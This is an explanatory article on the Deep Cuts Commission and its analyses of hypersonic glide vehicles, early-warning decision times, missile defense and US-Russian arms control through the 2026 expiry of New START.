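# The Deep Cuts Commission on emerging technologies, AI and strategic stability

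## What the commission is and the ideas its papers use

The Deep Cuts Commission is a nongovernmental group of German, Russian and US arms control experts, many of them former diplomats or officers, who advise governments on limiting nuclear weapons. It is named for its original aim of bringing the US and Russian arsenals far below their present size. The two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. Commission members and the authors they work with also study how newer technologies affect nuclear deterrence: hypersonic weapons (which maneuver through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound), missile defenses, cyber operations, satellites and artificial intelligence.

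### Who runs it, pays for it and sits on it

IFSH, a research institute in Hamburg, has coordinated the commission since it began work in 2013. Ulrich Kühn, who heads the institute's arms control program, founded the commission, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg* page. The Arms Control Association (ACA), a Washington advocacy and research group, helps coordinate it, and the German Federal Foreign Office funds it, according to the Deep Cuts Project's *About us* page. The city of Hamburg also supported the early reports. The members' recommendations tend to include a role for Germany, though German funding does not determine what they write. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preparing for Deep Cuts* (2014), for example, urged Germany to lead NATO toward a common policy on the short-range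 US nuclear bombs in Europe, some of which Germany hosts.

The commission once had a third partner, IMEMO, a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences that studies international relations and the world economy. IFSH's *Project on Challenges to Deep Nuclear Cuts Launched* lists IMEMO as a founding partner, and it was still a coordinator in December 2021, when the commission issued *How the U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue Can and Must Make Progress* (2021). A later, undated Deep Cuts Project notice of a change of leadership lists the ACA as the only partner and does not explain IMEMO's absence. The most likely reason is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Germany immediately froze joint activities with Russian state authorities, according to its research ministry, the BMBF, and German science organizations joined the freeze. The ministry's account does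 not single out IMEMO, so the connection is an inference.

Individual Russians stayed, and four of the 24 people on the Deep Cuts Project's *Senior Deep Cuts Commission* page hold posts at IMEMO. The first commission had 21 members, seven from each country. Current members include Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces; Lynn Rusten, who led the Washington work supporting the US negotiators of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons; and Götz Neuneck, a Hamburg physicist. The members' expertise is overwhelmingly in nuclear weapons, Russia and European security. Konstantin Bogdanov of IMEMO lists emerging technologies as a specialty and the journalist Elena Chernenko lists cyber security, but nobody lists artificial intelligence. The group therefore has more authority on how a nuclear command might react to a new technology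 than on what the technology can do.

A second body, the Young Deep Cuts Commission, consists of twelve younger experts from the same three countries. Its purpose is to train them, connect them with the senior members and produce new proposals, according to IFSH's *The Deep Cuts Project introduces its new young commission*.

### Whose views the papers express

The three joint reports, from 2014, 2015 and 2016, come closest to a common position. All commissioners endorsed each report's underlying assumptions but did not necessarily agree with every finding or recommendation, so readers cannot attribute any single proposal to a particular member. Kühn was the principal drafter of the 2016 report, working with Greg Thielmann, an American, and Andrei Zagorski, a Russian.

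Statements are shorter and respond to events, and their backing varies. Seventeen members signed the Deep Cuts Commission's *Turning the tide* (2021), published before that year's NATO and US-Russian summits. The statement of December 2021 has no list of names; members endorsed its recommendations as a group but reserved the right to disagree on individual points. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Restraint After New START* (2026) has 24 signatories, including project staff and outside experts. Only 16 of them appear on the current page of senior members, and six of the eight senior members who did not sign come from the Russian side. Their reasons are not public, and they did not necessarily disagree with the statement, but it is weaker evidence of agreement across the three countries than the title "joint statement" suggests.

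Working papers and issue briefs reflect only the views of the people who wrote them. In one working paper, Reif and Mizin, an American and a Russian expert, proposed that the United States reduce its own forces to the lowest level that deterrence requires, in the hope that this would put pressure on Russia to follow. Most of the detailed work on hypersonic weapons, cyber operations and AI appears in these papers and briefs.

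The Young Deep Cuts Commission follows the same practice. It publishes policy briefs by named authors, such as *Revitalizing U.S.-Russia Arms Control* (Chernavskikh, Fisher and Jaworek, 2022), and issues statements of its own. The young commission's *Don't Hold Arms Control Hostage to the Current Crisis* (2022), published in the month of the invasion, argued for keeping arms control separate from the conflict over Ukraine.

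### From warhead numbers to new technologies

In 2014 the Deep Cuts Commission saw new technology mainly as an obstacle to reductions. It wanted the United States and Russia each to cut from New START's limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to 1,000 warheads and 500 missiles and bombers. Washington was ready to negotiate, but Moscow first wanted answers on US missile defenses, long-range conventional precision weapons and possible weapons in space. The commission argued that the next cut should not wait for those answers, because none of these capabilities was likely to arrive soon and any effect on the nuclear balance would come well after New START. But it wanted talks on all of them to begin early.

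The war in eastern Ukraine changed the commission's task, and by the time of its *Strengthening Stability in Turbulent Times* (2015), members were trying to save existing agreements and prevent accidental clashes between Russian and NATO forces. They also proposed US-Russian consultations on hypersonic glide vehicles, which were still under development. A rocket lifts these weapons to high speed, and they then glide to their targets. In *Back from the Brink* (2016), the members conceded that deeper cuts had become more remote than in 2013. In 2021, the supporters of *Turning the tide* asked Presidents Biden and Putin to put missile defenses and hypersonic weapons on the agenda of regular talks. The publications listed in IFSH's *Challenges to Deep Cuts* also cover a widening range of topics, including an early brief on cyber security and nuclear stability and later work on the escalation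 risks of glide vehicles. Shannon Bugos, an analyst at the ACA, took on the project's work on emerging technologies.

The February 2026 signatories still wrote chiefly about the older concern of keeping warheads and launchers within limits. They listed missile defense among the topics for new talks but did not mention hypersonic weapons, cyber operations or AI by name.

### Stability in a two-country example

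Almost every paper relies on the idea of strategic stability, in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or build up their arsenals. In his foreword to *Back from the Brink*, former US defense secretary William Perry gave a more psychological definition, writing that Washington and Moscow use the term to mean mutual confidence that neither side is upsetting the nuclear balance. Both definitions matter because a country can feel vulnerable before it actually becomes so.

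Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles in fixed underground silos, with one warhead per missile. Each government would regard 20 warheads hitting its own territory as an intolerable disaster. If a surprise attack by A destroyed 70 percent of B's missiles, B would fire back the remaining 30, and A would suffer more than it could bear. B therefore has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as A knows this, it has no good reason to attack.

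Now A builds a missile defense that can shoot down 15 warheads. If A strikes first, 30 of B's missiles survive as before, but only 15 warheads get through, which is below the level A dreads. If B fires first, with all its missiles intact, 85 get through. In quiet times this may change little, since A could still retaliate and B would be mad to start a war. But if B's leaders came to believe in a crisis that an attack was near, they would expect to lose most of their deterrent by waiting. A's leaders know that B may be thinking this way, which gives them a reason to strike sooner. The two countries have lost *crisis stability*, the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or war.

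B can try to restore its threat of retaliation by building more missiles. If it has 117 and A can still destroy 70 percent of them, about 35 survive an attack and 20 reach A after the defense intercepts 15. But A now sees 17 additional missiles, which B could use just as well in a first strike, and A may order more interceptors or more missiles of its own. *Arms race stability* is the part of strategic stability that concerns this incentive to build more or new weapons. In this example, A damaged it by buying a purely defensive system.

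Another, cheaper remedy is for B to change its plans. Under a policy of *launch under attack*, B fires its missiles after its sensors detect A's attack and before A's warheads arrive. All 100 missiles have then left their silos before the warheads land, and 85 get through A's defense without B having built anything. The drawback is that B's leaders have little time to decide whether to start a nuclear launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and detecting and checking the attack uses up part of that time. If they launch on a false warning, B will have started a nuclear war.

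The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards, with weapons and a command system that can survive it. Countries usually rely on missile submarines at sea for this. In *Preparing for Deep Cuts*, the commission preferred this approach and criticized both countries for keeping thousands of warheads ready for rapid retaliation. It suggested declarations that leaders want hours or days, instead of minutes, to decide on nuclear use. It also wanted cuts to begin with the weapons most suited to a first strike and least likely to survive one. Missiles in silos fit that description best, though the commission admitted that no criterion would fit every country.

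Real governments do not know for certain what share of their missiles would survive, how well the other side's defenses would work or how many warheads would deter a particular leader. Russia objected to US programs in 2014 partly because the new systems might weaken its deterrent later, even if they could not do so then. Much of the disagreement about new technologies is about how far ahead, and how pessimistically, a cautious planner has to calculate.

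### Treaties and talks from 2002 to 2026

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles very small. It ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew, and no treaty has limited such defenses since.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited offensive weapons. It entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each country could have at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each country could also have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Inspections and data exchanges let each side check on the other. In early 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed. A separate treaty, the Intermediate-Range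 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but it collapsed in 2019.

Biden and Putin agreed on a Strategic Stability Dialogue at their Geneva summit on 16 June 2021. Officials set up two working groups, one on the principles and goals of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to include non-nuclear technologies. The two sides had held two rounds of talks by December 2021. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

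New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to News Ghana's *Nuclear Arms Experts Urge Restraint After Historic Treaty Expires*. The treaty's consultative body was due to open a meeting in Cairo in late November 2022, which would have been its first since 2021, but the meeting did not take place as planned. Both commissions lamented this in IFSH's *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but continued to respect the numerical limits.

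On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year beyond the treaty's end if the United States did the same. President Trump said on 5 October that this sounded like a good idea. But the United States never formally replied, and Trump eventually rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no bilateral agreement limiting their nuclear arms for the first time in decades.

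*Restraint After New START* asked both governments to keep to the old limits anyway and to restart talks as soon as possible. But US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 4 February that real arms control was impossible without China, whose arsenal is growing fast (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, added that the United States could enlarge and diversify its own forces (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered on 6 February that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage, and that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first.

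## Hypersonic weapons and early warning: what calculation shows

General John Hyten told the US Senate in 2019 that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon might take half that time or less. He later raised the prospect of a surprise nuclear first strike with such weapons. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said that a Chinese hypersonic test came very close to a "Sputnik moment". Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) compared these claims with calculated flight times in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, the commission's Issue Brief 17. Steve Fetter is a public policy professor and former White House science official, Tim Thies is a researcher at IFSH, and Victor Mizin is a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator now at IMEMO. They found most of the alarm unwarranted but saw two real problems: radar confirms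 a glide vehicle attack late, and the country under attack cannot tell where the weapon is going.

### Flight times

Glide vehicles differ from ordinary long-range ballistic missiles in their path, not in speed alone, since ballistic missiles already reach 20 times the speed of sound. A reentry vehicle on the usual, most energy-efficient trajectory climbs more than 1,000 km into space and falls back. A glide vehicle reenters the atmosphere early, pulls up and glides at an altitude of 40 to 50 km before diving at its target. Its route is shorter, but the air slows it throughout the glide.

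The flight times in the brief come from *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021), which simulated a glide vehicle and a reentry vehicle of equal mass on the same rocket. At a range of 6,000 km, the glider takes 19 minutes and the reentry vehicle 25. At 8,500 km the gap narrows, with times of 28 and 31 minutes, because drag has had longer to slow the glider. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km. But a ballistic missile on a flatter, *depressed* trajectory arrives 2 to 4 minutes before the glider. Nuclear planners have had to account for such trajectories for decades.

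Hyten added that the flight time would depend on the weapon's design and launch point. A glider fired from close to the US coast could well arrive in 15 minutes, but so could a ballistic missile fired from the same place.

Maneuverability is not entirely new either. The United States put a steerable reentry vehicle on its Pershing II missile in the 1980s, and Fetter and colleagues concluded that gliders are no more accurate than weapons of that type. A glider can turn much earlier and farther, which might let a US weapon reach North Korea without crossing Russia or China. Fetter and colleagues doubted this was worth much, since an aircraft or a well-placed submarine could also avoid the overflight.

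### Why interceptors miss gliders, and why that may be stabilizing

The main US defenses against long-range missiles try to hit warheads in space, in the middle of their flight. Each interceptor finds its target with an infrared sensor, and below about 100 km the heat of flying through air would blind that sensor, so it can't hit a glider at 40 to 50 km. Patriot and similar systems work at lower altitudes, and Ukraine has used one to shoot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, air-launched ballistic missiles that share some features with gliders. But these systems protect only small areas, such as an airfield. An interceptor could in principle destroy the rocket before it releases the glider, but the rocket burns for only three to five minutes, deep inside Russia or China.

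Fetter and colleagues drew a reassuring conclusion from this. In the two-country example above, A's defense could stop 15 of B's 30 surviving warheads. If those missiles carried gliders and A had only midcourse interceptors, all 30 would get through. B could rely on its second-strike capability without building 17 more missiles, and A would have less reason to expect B to fire early in a crisis.

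The altitudes follow from physics, but the conclusion about stability is a judgment about how governments will react. That judgment fits Russia's motives reasonably well. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, attributed Russia's nuclear modernization partly to a long-held fear that US missile defense will one day weaken its ability to retaliate. But A may not leave its defenses as they are. The United States has proposed an interceptor designed to hit gliders in mid-glide, and if it works, the competition between offense and defense will resume at a lower altitude. The argument also applies only to nuclear gliders held for retaliation, not to conventional ones, which a country might use against the other side's missiles.

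### Two minutes to decide

The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles under attack. According to the brief, US doctrine permits this only if two kinds of sensor have detected the attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust about a minute after launch, and ground radars later pick up the warheads. The two systems work on different physical principles, so a single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

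Gliders interfere with the radar half of this rule because they fly low, and the Earth's curvature hides them from radar until they are closer. A ground radar has a line of sight to an object 1,000 km up from more than 3,000 km away, but to an object 50 km up from only about 800 km. Fetter and colleagues calculated the consequence for a Russian missile fired from Dombarovsky, in the southern Urals, at the US missile base at Minot, North Dakota. The route passes almost directly over the US warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which makes it the most favorable case for radar detection. They assumed the president must order a launch at least nine minutes before impact for all the US missiles to get away in time.

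| Minutes | Reentry vehicle | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| Launch to radar detection at Thule | 9 | 18 |
| Launch to last possible order | 23 | 20 |
| Launch to impact at Minot | 32 | 29 |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 14 | 2 |
| Time to decide after satellite detection alone | 22 | 19 |

The last row, a subtraction that does not appear in the brief, resolves an apparent contradiction. Fetter and colleagues wrote that gliders "would not raise concerns about surprise attack or reduced warning time", yet by their own figures, gliders cut the decision time from 14 minutes to 2. The quoted statement is roughly true of satellite warning, which shrinks by only three minutes. *Confirmed* warning shrinks by 12 minutes, nine because radar detects the glider later and three because the glider arrives sooner.

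A president facing such an attack could therefore know about it for 17 minutes and still lack the confirmation that doctrine requires. Fetter and colleagues expected that Washington might relax this rule if gliders became numerous. It could instead accept two infrared signals, the flare of the launch and the glow of the hot glider, ideally from different satellite systems. That would restore most of the warning time. But because both signals would be infrared, the relaxed rule would guard against false alarms less well than one that also requires radar.

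### How well the numbers hold up

The flight times look reliable. Tracy and Wright modeled their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental US vehicle, using measurements that *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton 2015) derived from its test flights. Russia's Avangard may perform differently. The most important property is the ratio of lift to drag, which Acton estimated at 2.6 for the HTV-2. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy 2023) varied this ratio for a smaller, shorter-range glider and found that it changed the range considerably but had little effect on the time needed to cover a given distance. Hyten's claim would therefore probably still be wrong for a better glider.

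Satellites can probably also follow a glider. Tracy and Wright calculated that a glider starting at 6 km per second would be bright enough for the older US warning satellites, which date from the 1970s, to detect for its first 19 minutes of gliding. Newer satellites should see it for almost the whole glide, but this estimate is based on the likely performance of a similar system because the real specifications are secret.

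The decision table is less certain. Fetter and colleagues labeled it as their own calculation and did not explain the method. Tracy and Wright's figures allow a rough check. Their glider is 3,100 km from its launch site after about 10 minutes and then travels at a little under 6 km per second. Thule is about 5,400 km from Dombarovsky, so the glider would pass over the radar at about minute 17 and come into view two or three minutes earlier. Detection at minute 14 or 15 would leave five or six minutes for a decision instead of two, which is still less than half of the original 14. The two-minute figure may reflect a slower early flight or time for the radar to establish a track.

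The table also compares the glider only with a reentry vehicle on the usual high trajectory. A reentry vehicle on a depressed trajectory would reach Minot sooner than the glider, and its lower path would also delay radar detection, so some of the warning time could already be lost without gliders. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, could avoid the north-facing US radars by flying over the Southern Hemisphere, with or without gliders.

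The table's implications for Moscow are also unclear. Russia is assumed to have its own launch-under-attack option, but outsiders do not know whether it requires radar confirmation.

### How many gliders there are

An attacker would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of the 400 US missile silos, and Russia has far fewer. It has put its Avangard glider on a small number of converted Soviet-era missiles in two regiments at Dombarovsky, and work at the second was still under way in March 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The last known Avangard test was in December 2018. Podvig (2026), in *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, inferred from airspace closures and local warnings that Russia planned another for early September 2026 and called it off.

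Sarmat could eventually carry Avangard as well. Sarmat's flight in May 2026 was only its second confirmed success, after at least three failures, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. Satellite images from June suggest that Russia may since have loaded a Sarmat into a silo in Siberia, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis reported in Shoaib (2026), *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*. Kristensen and colleagues expected only a few Sarmats to carry gliders.

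China has more hypersonic weapons, but most are for regional use. *China's Growing Regional Ballistic Missile Arsenal*, in The War Zone, reports that the Pentagon credited China with 600 "boosted hypersonic" missiles. That category includes air-launched ballistic missiles, so China has fewer than 600 gliders. It has tested gliders of intercontinental range, but *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it keeps nearly all of its roughly 620 nuclear warheads apart from their launchers. A sudden Chinese glider attack on the silos is therefore even less plausible than a Russian one.

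The United States was not known to be developing nuclear-armed gliders as of mid-May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its conventional program is close to fielding a weapon. The Army and Navy successfully launched their common hypersonic missile on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*. The same report cites an Army official who said that month that the first battery of Dark Eagle, the Army's version, would soon receive operational missiles. By the end of April, US military officials had asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

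Advocates of a faster US program also worry about these regional weapons. In *The hypersonic imperative*, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that Russia and China have gained an advantage that endangers US forward bases and undermines deterrence. That argument is largely about conventional war, so intercontinental flight times do not settle it.

### Not knowing the target

The problem in the decision table would take hundreds of gliders to create, but a single glider could create the other danger. Radar operators can calculate roughly where a ballistic missile's warhead will land once the missile's engines stop, but a glider can keep changing course, which leaves its target uncertain. Fetter and colleagues called this uncertainty *target ambiguity* and considered it a possible cause of inadvertent escalation in a war between Russia and NATO.

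Suppose NATO fires a conventional glider at a Russian airfield, and the glider could also reach a nuclear command post and an early-warning radar. Russian officers might believe that the command post or nearby missiles are the target and fire those missiles before they lose them. If they fear the radar is the target, they might expect a larger attack and try to limit it by striking NATO's aircraft and launchers. They might also hit a few valuable targets, or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to deter the attack they expect. NATO would then have to respond to an escalation it had not meant to provoke.

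Two things make it more tempting for an opponent to assume the worst about these weapons. Governments are vague about what gliders are for. The United States has described its own both as a tactical advantage and as a means of attacking enemy missiles preemptively, and Russia's shorter-range missiles can usually carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Gliders are also expensive, so an opponent may assume that nobody would waste one on a minor target.

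Physics limits where a glider can strike late in its flight. Tracy and Wright found that once a glider has slowed too much for the newer satellites to see it, it can turn aside by at most about 200 km and fly about 400 km farther. The area still at risk is about the size of Pennsylvania, and ground radar would soon narrow it down. But leaders who want to launch their missiles before they are destroyed have to decide earlier, when the glider can still reach many more places.

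Whether officers would react in these ways is a matter of judgment that the brief's calculations don't address. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, as summarized by Kristensen and colleagues, makes the concern about radars and command posts more credible, because one of its conditions for nuclear use is an attack on critical infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Another condition is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or hypersonic vehicles across the border, which a lone glider would not meet. Russia's use of Kinzhal missiles in Ukraine has not led to nuclear war, but Ukraine has no nuclear forces to lose, so that experience is weak evidence about a war with NATO.

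### What governments could do about it

Fetter and colleagues wanted each government to first decide internally what its gliders are for. Washington and Moscow could then brief each other on those missions, much as the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss their doctrines. This would address the vagueness, though an opponent might not trust a peacetime briefing once a war had begun. They also proposed keeping a hotline open between military commanders, so that one could explain a launch while the glider is in the air, though the other would have to believe the explanation within minutes.

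Another proposal is that only the president or defense minister should be able to authorize the launch of gliders that can threaten the other side's strategic nuclear forces. Either government could adopt this rule alone, and nobody would need to verify it. It would have a military drawback, since armed forces want these weapons partly to hit targets that may soon move.

Limiting the number of hypersonic weapons would require an agreement. New START counted Avangard because it sits on an intercontinental missile, and inspectors could have adapted their method of confirming how many reentry vehicles a missile carries. The treaty has expired, but a successor could use the same procedure. New START did not cover gliders with ranges below 5,500 km. The brief suggests exchanging data on where the launchers for these gliders are and how many weapons each can carry, with inspections at their bases.

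If governments refused inspections, they could put visible markings on the launchers. The United States has fitted its nuclear-capable B-52 bombers with small fins, visible to satellites, that distinguish them from bombers that carry only conventional weapons. Similar features on trucks and ships would let the other side count the marked launchers and calculate the maximum number of gliders they could hold. The method would miss launchers that a country hid or left unmarked.

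*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) criticized earlier arms control proposals for paying too little attention to the particular features of hypersonic weapons. That criticism partly applies here. Fetter and colleagues acknowledged that their verification methods would work equally well for ballistic and cruise missiles, and a cap on gliders would not help an officer determine where an incoming one was headed. The briefings, the hotline and the stricter launch authority are better suited to the danger and would be easier to adopt while relations are bad. Each government could begin by reviewing its own launch rules without waiting for the other.

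## Missile defense and the agenda for arms control talks: what history shows

Russia developed its Avangard glider to get past US missile defenses, even though those defenses could not have stopped a large attack by its older missiles. Russian nuclear analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, historian James Cameron and former US ambassador Steven Pifer saw this as part of a pattern in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* (2021), the commission's Working Paper 14. They argued that after six decades of work no country has a defense that could blunt a major nuclear attack, yet the prospect of better defenses keeps driving rivals to build new weapons. Their history can show that new weapons followed new defenses and that officials linked the two, but not what governments would have built without those defenses.

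### Three periods

Until 1972 no agreement limited the long-range missiles or missile defenses of the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1964 the Soviet Union paraded Galosh, a nuclear-armed interceptor for the defense of Moscow. Some US intelligence analysts believed that an air defense system near Tallinn could also stop long-range missiles, and US officials began to fear that the Soviet Union would defend its whole territory. The Pentagon responded with MIRVs, which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. But the Soviet Union gave up its plans for a nationwide defense, one of which was impossible with the radars and computers of the time, and built only the system around Moscow. The US response to a nationwide defense that never existed created a new danger, since one or two warheads could now destroy a missile carrying as many as ten.

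From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses in the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country could defend two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and after 1974 only one site. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within a year. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against a full Soviet attack. The plan contradicted the treaty's basic purpose, but it never went beyond research.

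After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. By 2021 they had reportedly hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. New START allowed Russia to put more than 1,400 warheads on its long-range missiles. That treaty's limits have now ended too so, as before 1972, no treaty limits the size of the two countries' missile defenses or long-range nuclear arsenals.

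### Why a weak defense still worries a rival

As the two-country example showed, a defense can tempt either side to fire first. According to Baklitskiy and colleagues, Russian and Chinese planners appear to fear a US first strike that is mainly or even entirely conventional. In this scenario, precise non-nuclear weapons would disable much of their nuclear force, and US interceptors would shoot down the surviving missiles. The planners may find this more believable than a nuclear first strike because a US president might be more willing to order it.

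Some missile defenses do not have this effect. The system that President Nixon proposed in 1969, later built in North Dakota, was meant mainly to protect missile silos. Such a defense helps a country retaliate by helping its missiles survive an attack, but it does little to protect the country's cities.

Interceptors are also a poor investment against a major power. Baklitskiy and colleagues assumed that a US ground-based interceptor costs $65 million and has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If each shot is independent, three interceptors have a 91 percent chance of destroying one warhead (1 − 0.45³), for $195 million. If the missile also releases three decoys that US sensors can't distinguish from the warhead, the defender fires one interceptor at each of the four objects. If all four miss, firing three more at each brings the total to 16 interceptors and $1.04 billion for one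 warhead. An attacker can add another warhead or decoy for far less than the price of one interceptor. The calculation leaves out the value of a city the defense might save, which is why Baklitskiy and colleagues still accepted a small defense against North Korea.

Russia reacts to such defenses anyway because weapons take so long to develop. In March 2018 Putin unveiled the Avangard glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, all of which had been in development for a decade or more. Russian planners choosing weapons for the 2040s have to guess what US defenses will look like by then, with no treaty to rule out the worst case.

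### How much missile defense explains

The British and French cases fit the argument well. During the Cold War, Britain spent about £1 billion on its Chevaline system to get submarine warheads past Moscow's missile defenses. France set aside roughly one submarine's worth of missiles to overwhelm them. When Britain raised the cap on its nuclear stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, its defense secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russian missile defenses, but only when pressed. The official review had been vague about the reason.

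The evidence from Russia is mixed. In the Deep Cuts Commission's *Incorporating Missile Defense in Strategic Arms Control* (Issue Brief 12, 2020), Greg Thielmann, a retired US diplomat and intelligence official, noted that Putin stressed the new weapons' ability to defeat US defenses. Avangard grew out of a Soviet project of the late 1980s that was partly a response to Reagan's missile defense plan. That supports the idea that Moscow reacts to defenses that are planned but not built, but it also means that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 did not start the project. Russia had invested little in its nuclear forces during the 1990s and would have needed new missiles in any case. Prestige may also have played a part.

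The evidence is weaker for China. Baklitskiy and colleagues called the motives for its new missile silos unclear. Thielmann was more confident that US defenses had contributed, and cited China's economic retaliation against South Korea in 2017 over a US missile defense radar. The retaliation shows that China took the radar seriously, but it doesn't explain why China later built silos. More missiles would also help China survive a precise conventional attack, whether or not the US had interceptors.

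Warhead numbers don't follow the three periods neatly either. Both arsenals kept growing while the ABM Treaty limited defenses, and by 1990 US long-range missiles carried 8,210 warheads and Soviet ones 9,416 under the counting rules of the time. Russia agreed to another round of cuts when it signed New START in 2010, although US defenses had no limits by then.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that missile defense influences which weapons rivals choose and makes further cuts harder to agree on. After the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, though its military had already resisted the ban. Thielmann thought missile defense was also one reason Putin rejected President Obama's 2013 offer to cut strategic forces by another third.

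Changes in US policy make it harder for advocates of missile defense to dismiss Russia's fears as its own problem. In 2010 US defense secretary Robert Gates told Congress that the system was not aimed at Russia, and that trying to make Russia's arsenal useless would be "enormously destabilizing". In 2019 President Trump said the goal was to destroy any missile launched at the United States from anywhere. Stone (2026) argued in *A response to the opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome* that the threat is no longer hypothetical and that the United States may finally have the technology and the political will to meet it. If he is right about the technology, Russia and China have more reason to respond.

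A better argument for a small defense is that a few interceptors might stop an accidental launch, which the threat of retaliation can't prevent. Thielmann doubted that interceptors would do much to dissuade a North Korean leader whom the threat of US retaliation already deters.

### Separate caps or a single ceiling

Baklitskiy and colleagues wanted to keep today's limited missile defenses from growing enough to threaten a major power's ability to retaliate. Their easiest measures would give each side more information about the other's defenses. The United States and Russia could tell each other every year how many interceptors and radars they have and how many they plan for each of the next ten years. The United States reportedly offered this in 2013, but Russia did not accept. Each side could also observe the other's interceptor tests with its own instruments, as a US official suggested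 in 2011 for the SM-3, a ship-based US Navy interceptor.

They also proposed banning interceptors in space, either permanently or for 10 to 15 years. The two governments could also agree on how large a US defense would be adequate against North Korea but harmless to Russia. Washington could state this as a limit on its plans, or both sides could adopt a cap, either binding or only political. The suggested cap was 125 strategic interceptors for each side, about double the 64 that the United States planned for 2030 and the 68 around Moscow.

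That cap looks safe for Russia but less so for China, which in 2021 had about 178 warheads on missiles that the authors counted against US defenses. Suppose a first strike destroyed 70 percent of them, as in the two-country example, leaving 53. With three shots at each warhead and the success rate above, 125 interceptors could stop about 37 of those, and 16 would get through. Decoys would help more get through, and China's force has since grown, but the example suggests why the authors said only that the cap would "arguably" leave China's deterrent intact.

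A cap on interceptors would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count silos in Alaska, but they can't show which missiles a warship carries, and neither navy wants to reveal this. Excluding the newer version of the ship-launched SM-3 from the cap would leave a large gap, because it destroyed a target resembling a long-range missile's warhead in 2020.

Thielmann preferred one ceiling covering both offensive and defensive weapons. His illustration used a ceiling of 1,000 and counted two interceptors as one warhead, because a defender would probably fire more than one at each target. A side with 50 interceptors could then keep 975 warheads, and every two additional interceptors would lower that number by one. He also wanted a separate maximum of 100 interceptors and a ban on basing them at sea or in space.

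This would force military planners and members of Congress to weigh interceptors against warheads, which separate caps would not do. But whether it compensates the other side depends on the exchange rate. In the invented example, a rival without interceptors may keep 50 more warheads than the defender. If a first strike destroys 70 percent of those extra warheads, 15 survive, which offsets the roughly 15 warheads that 50 interceptors fired three at a time would stop. At Thielmann's rate, the rival gets only 25 extra warheads, of which seven or eight survive. He chose that rate as an illustration, and negotiators would have to argue about interceptor performance before setting a real one.

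### Interceptors in space

In 2021 no country appeared to have a serious program for interceptors in space, so a ban would have required countries to give up little. The United States now has such a program as part of Trump's Golden Dome, which includes satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) called this the most contentious element of Golden Dome. The Pentagon may spend up to $3.2 billion on prototypes and wants the first in orbit in 2027, according to *Amerykanie wyślą broń na orbitę. Gwiezdne wojny to już nie science fiction* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

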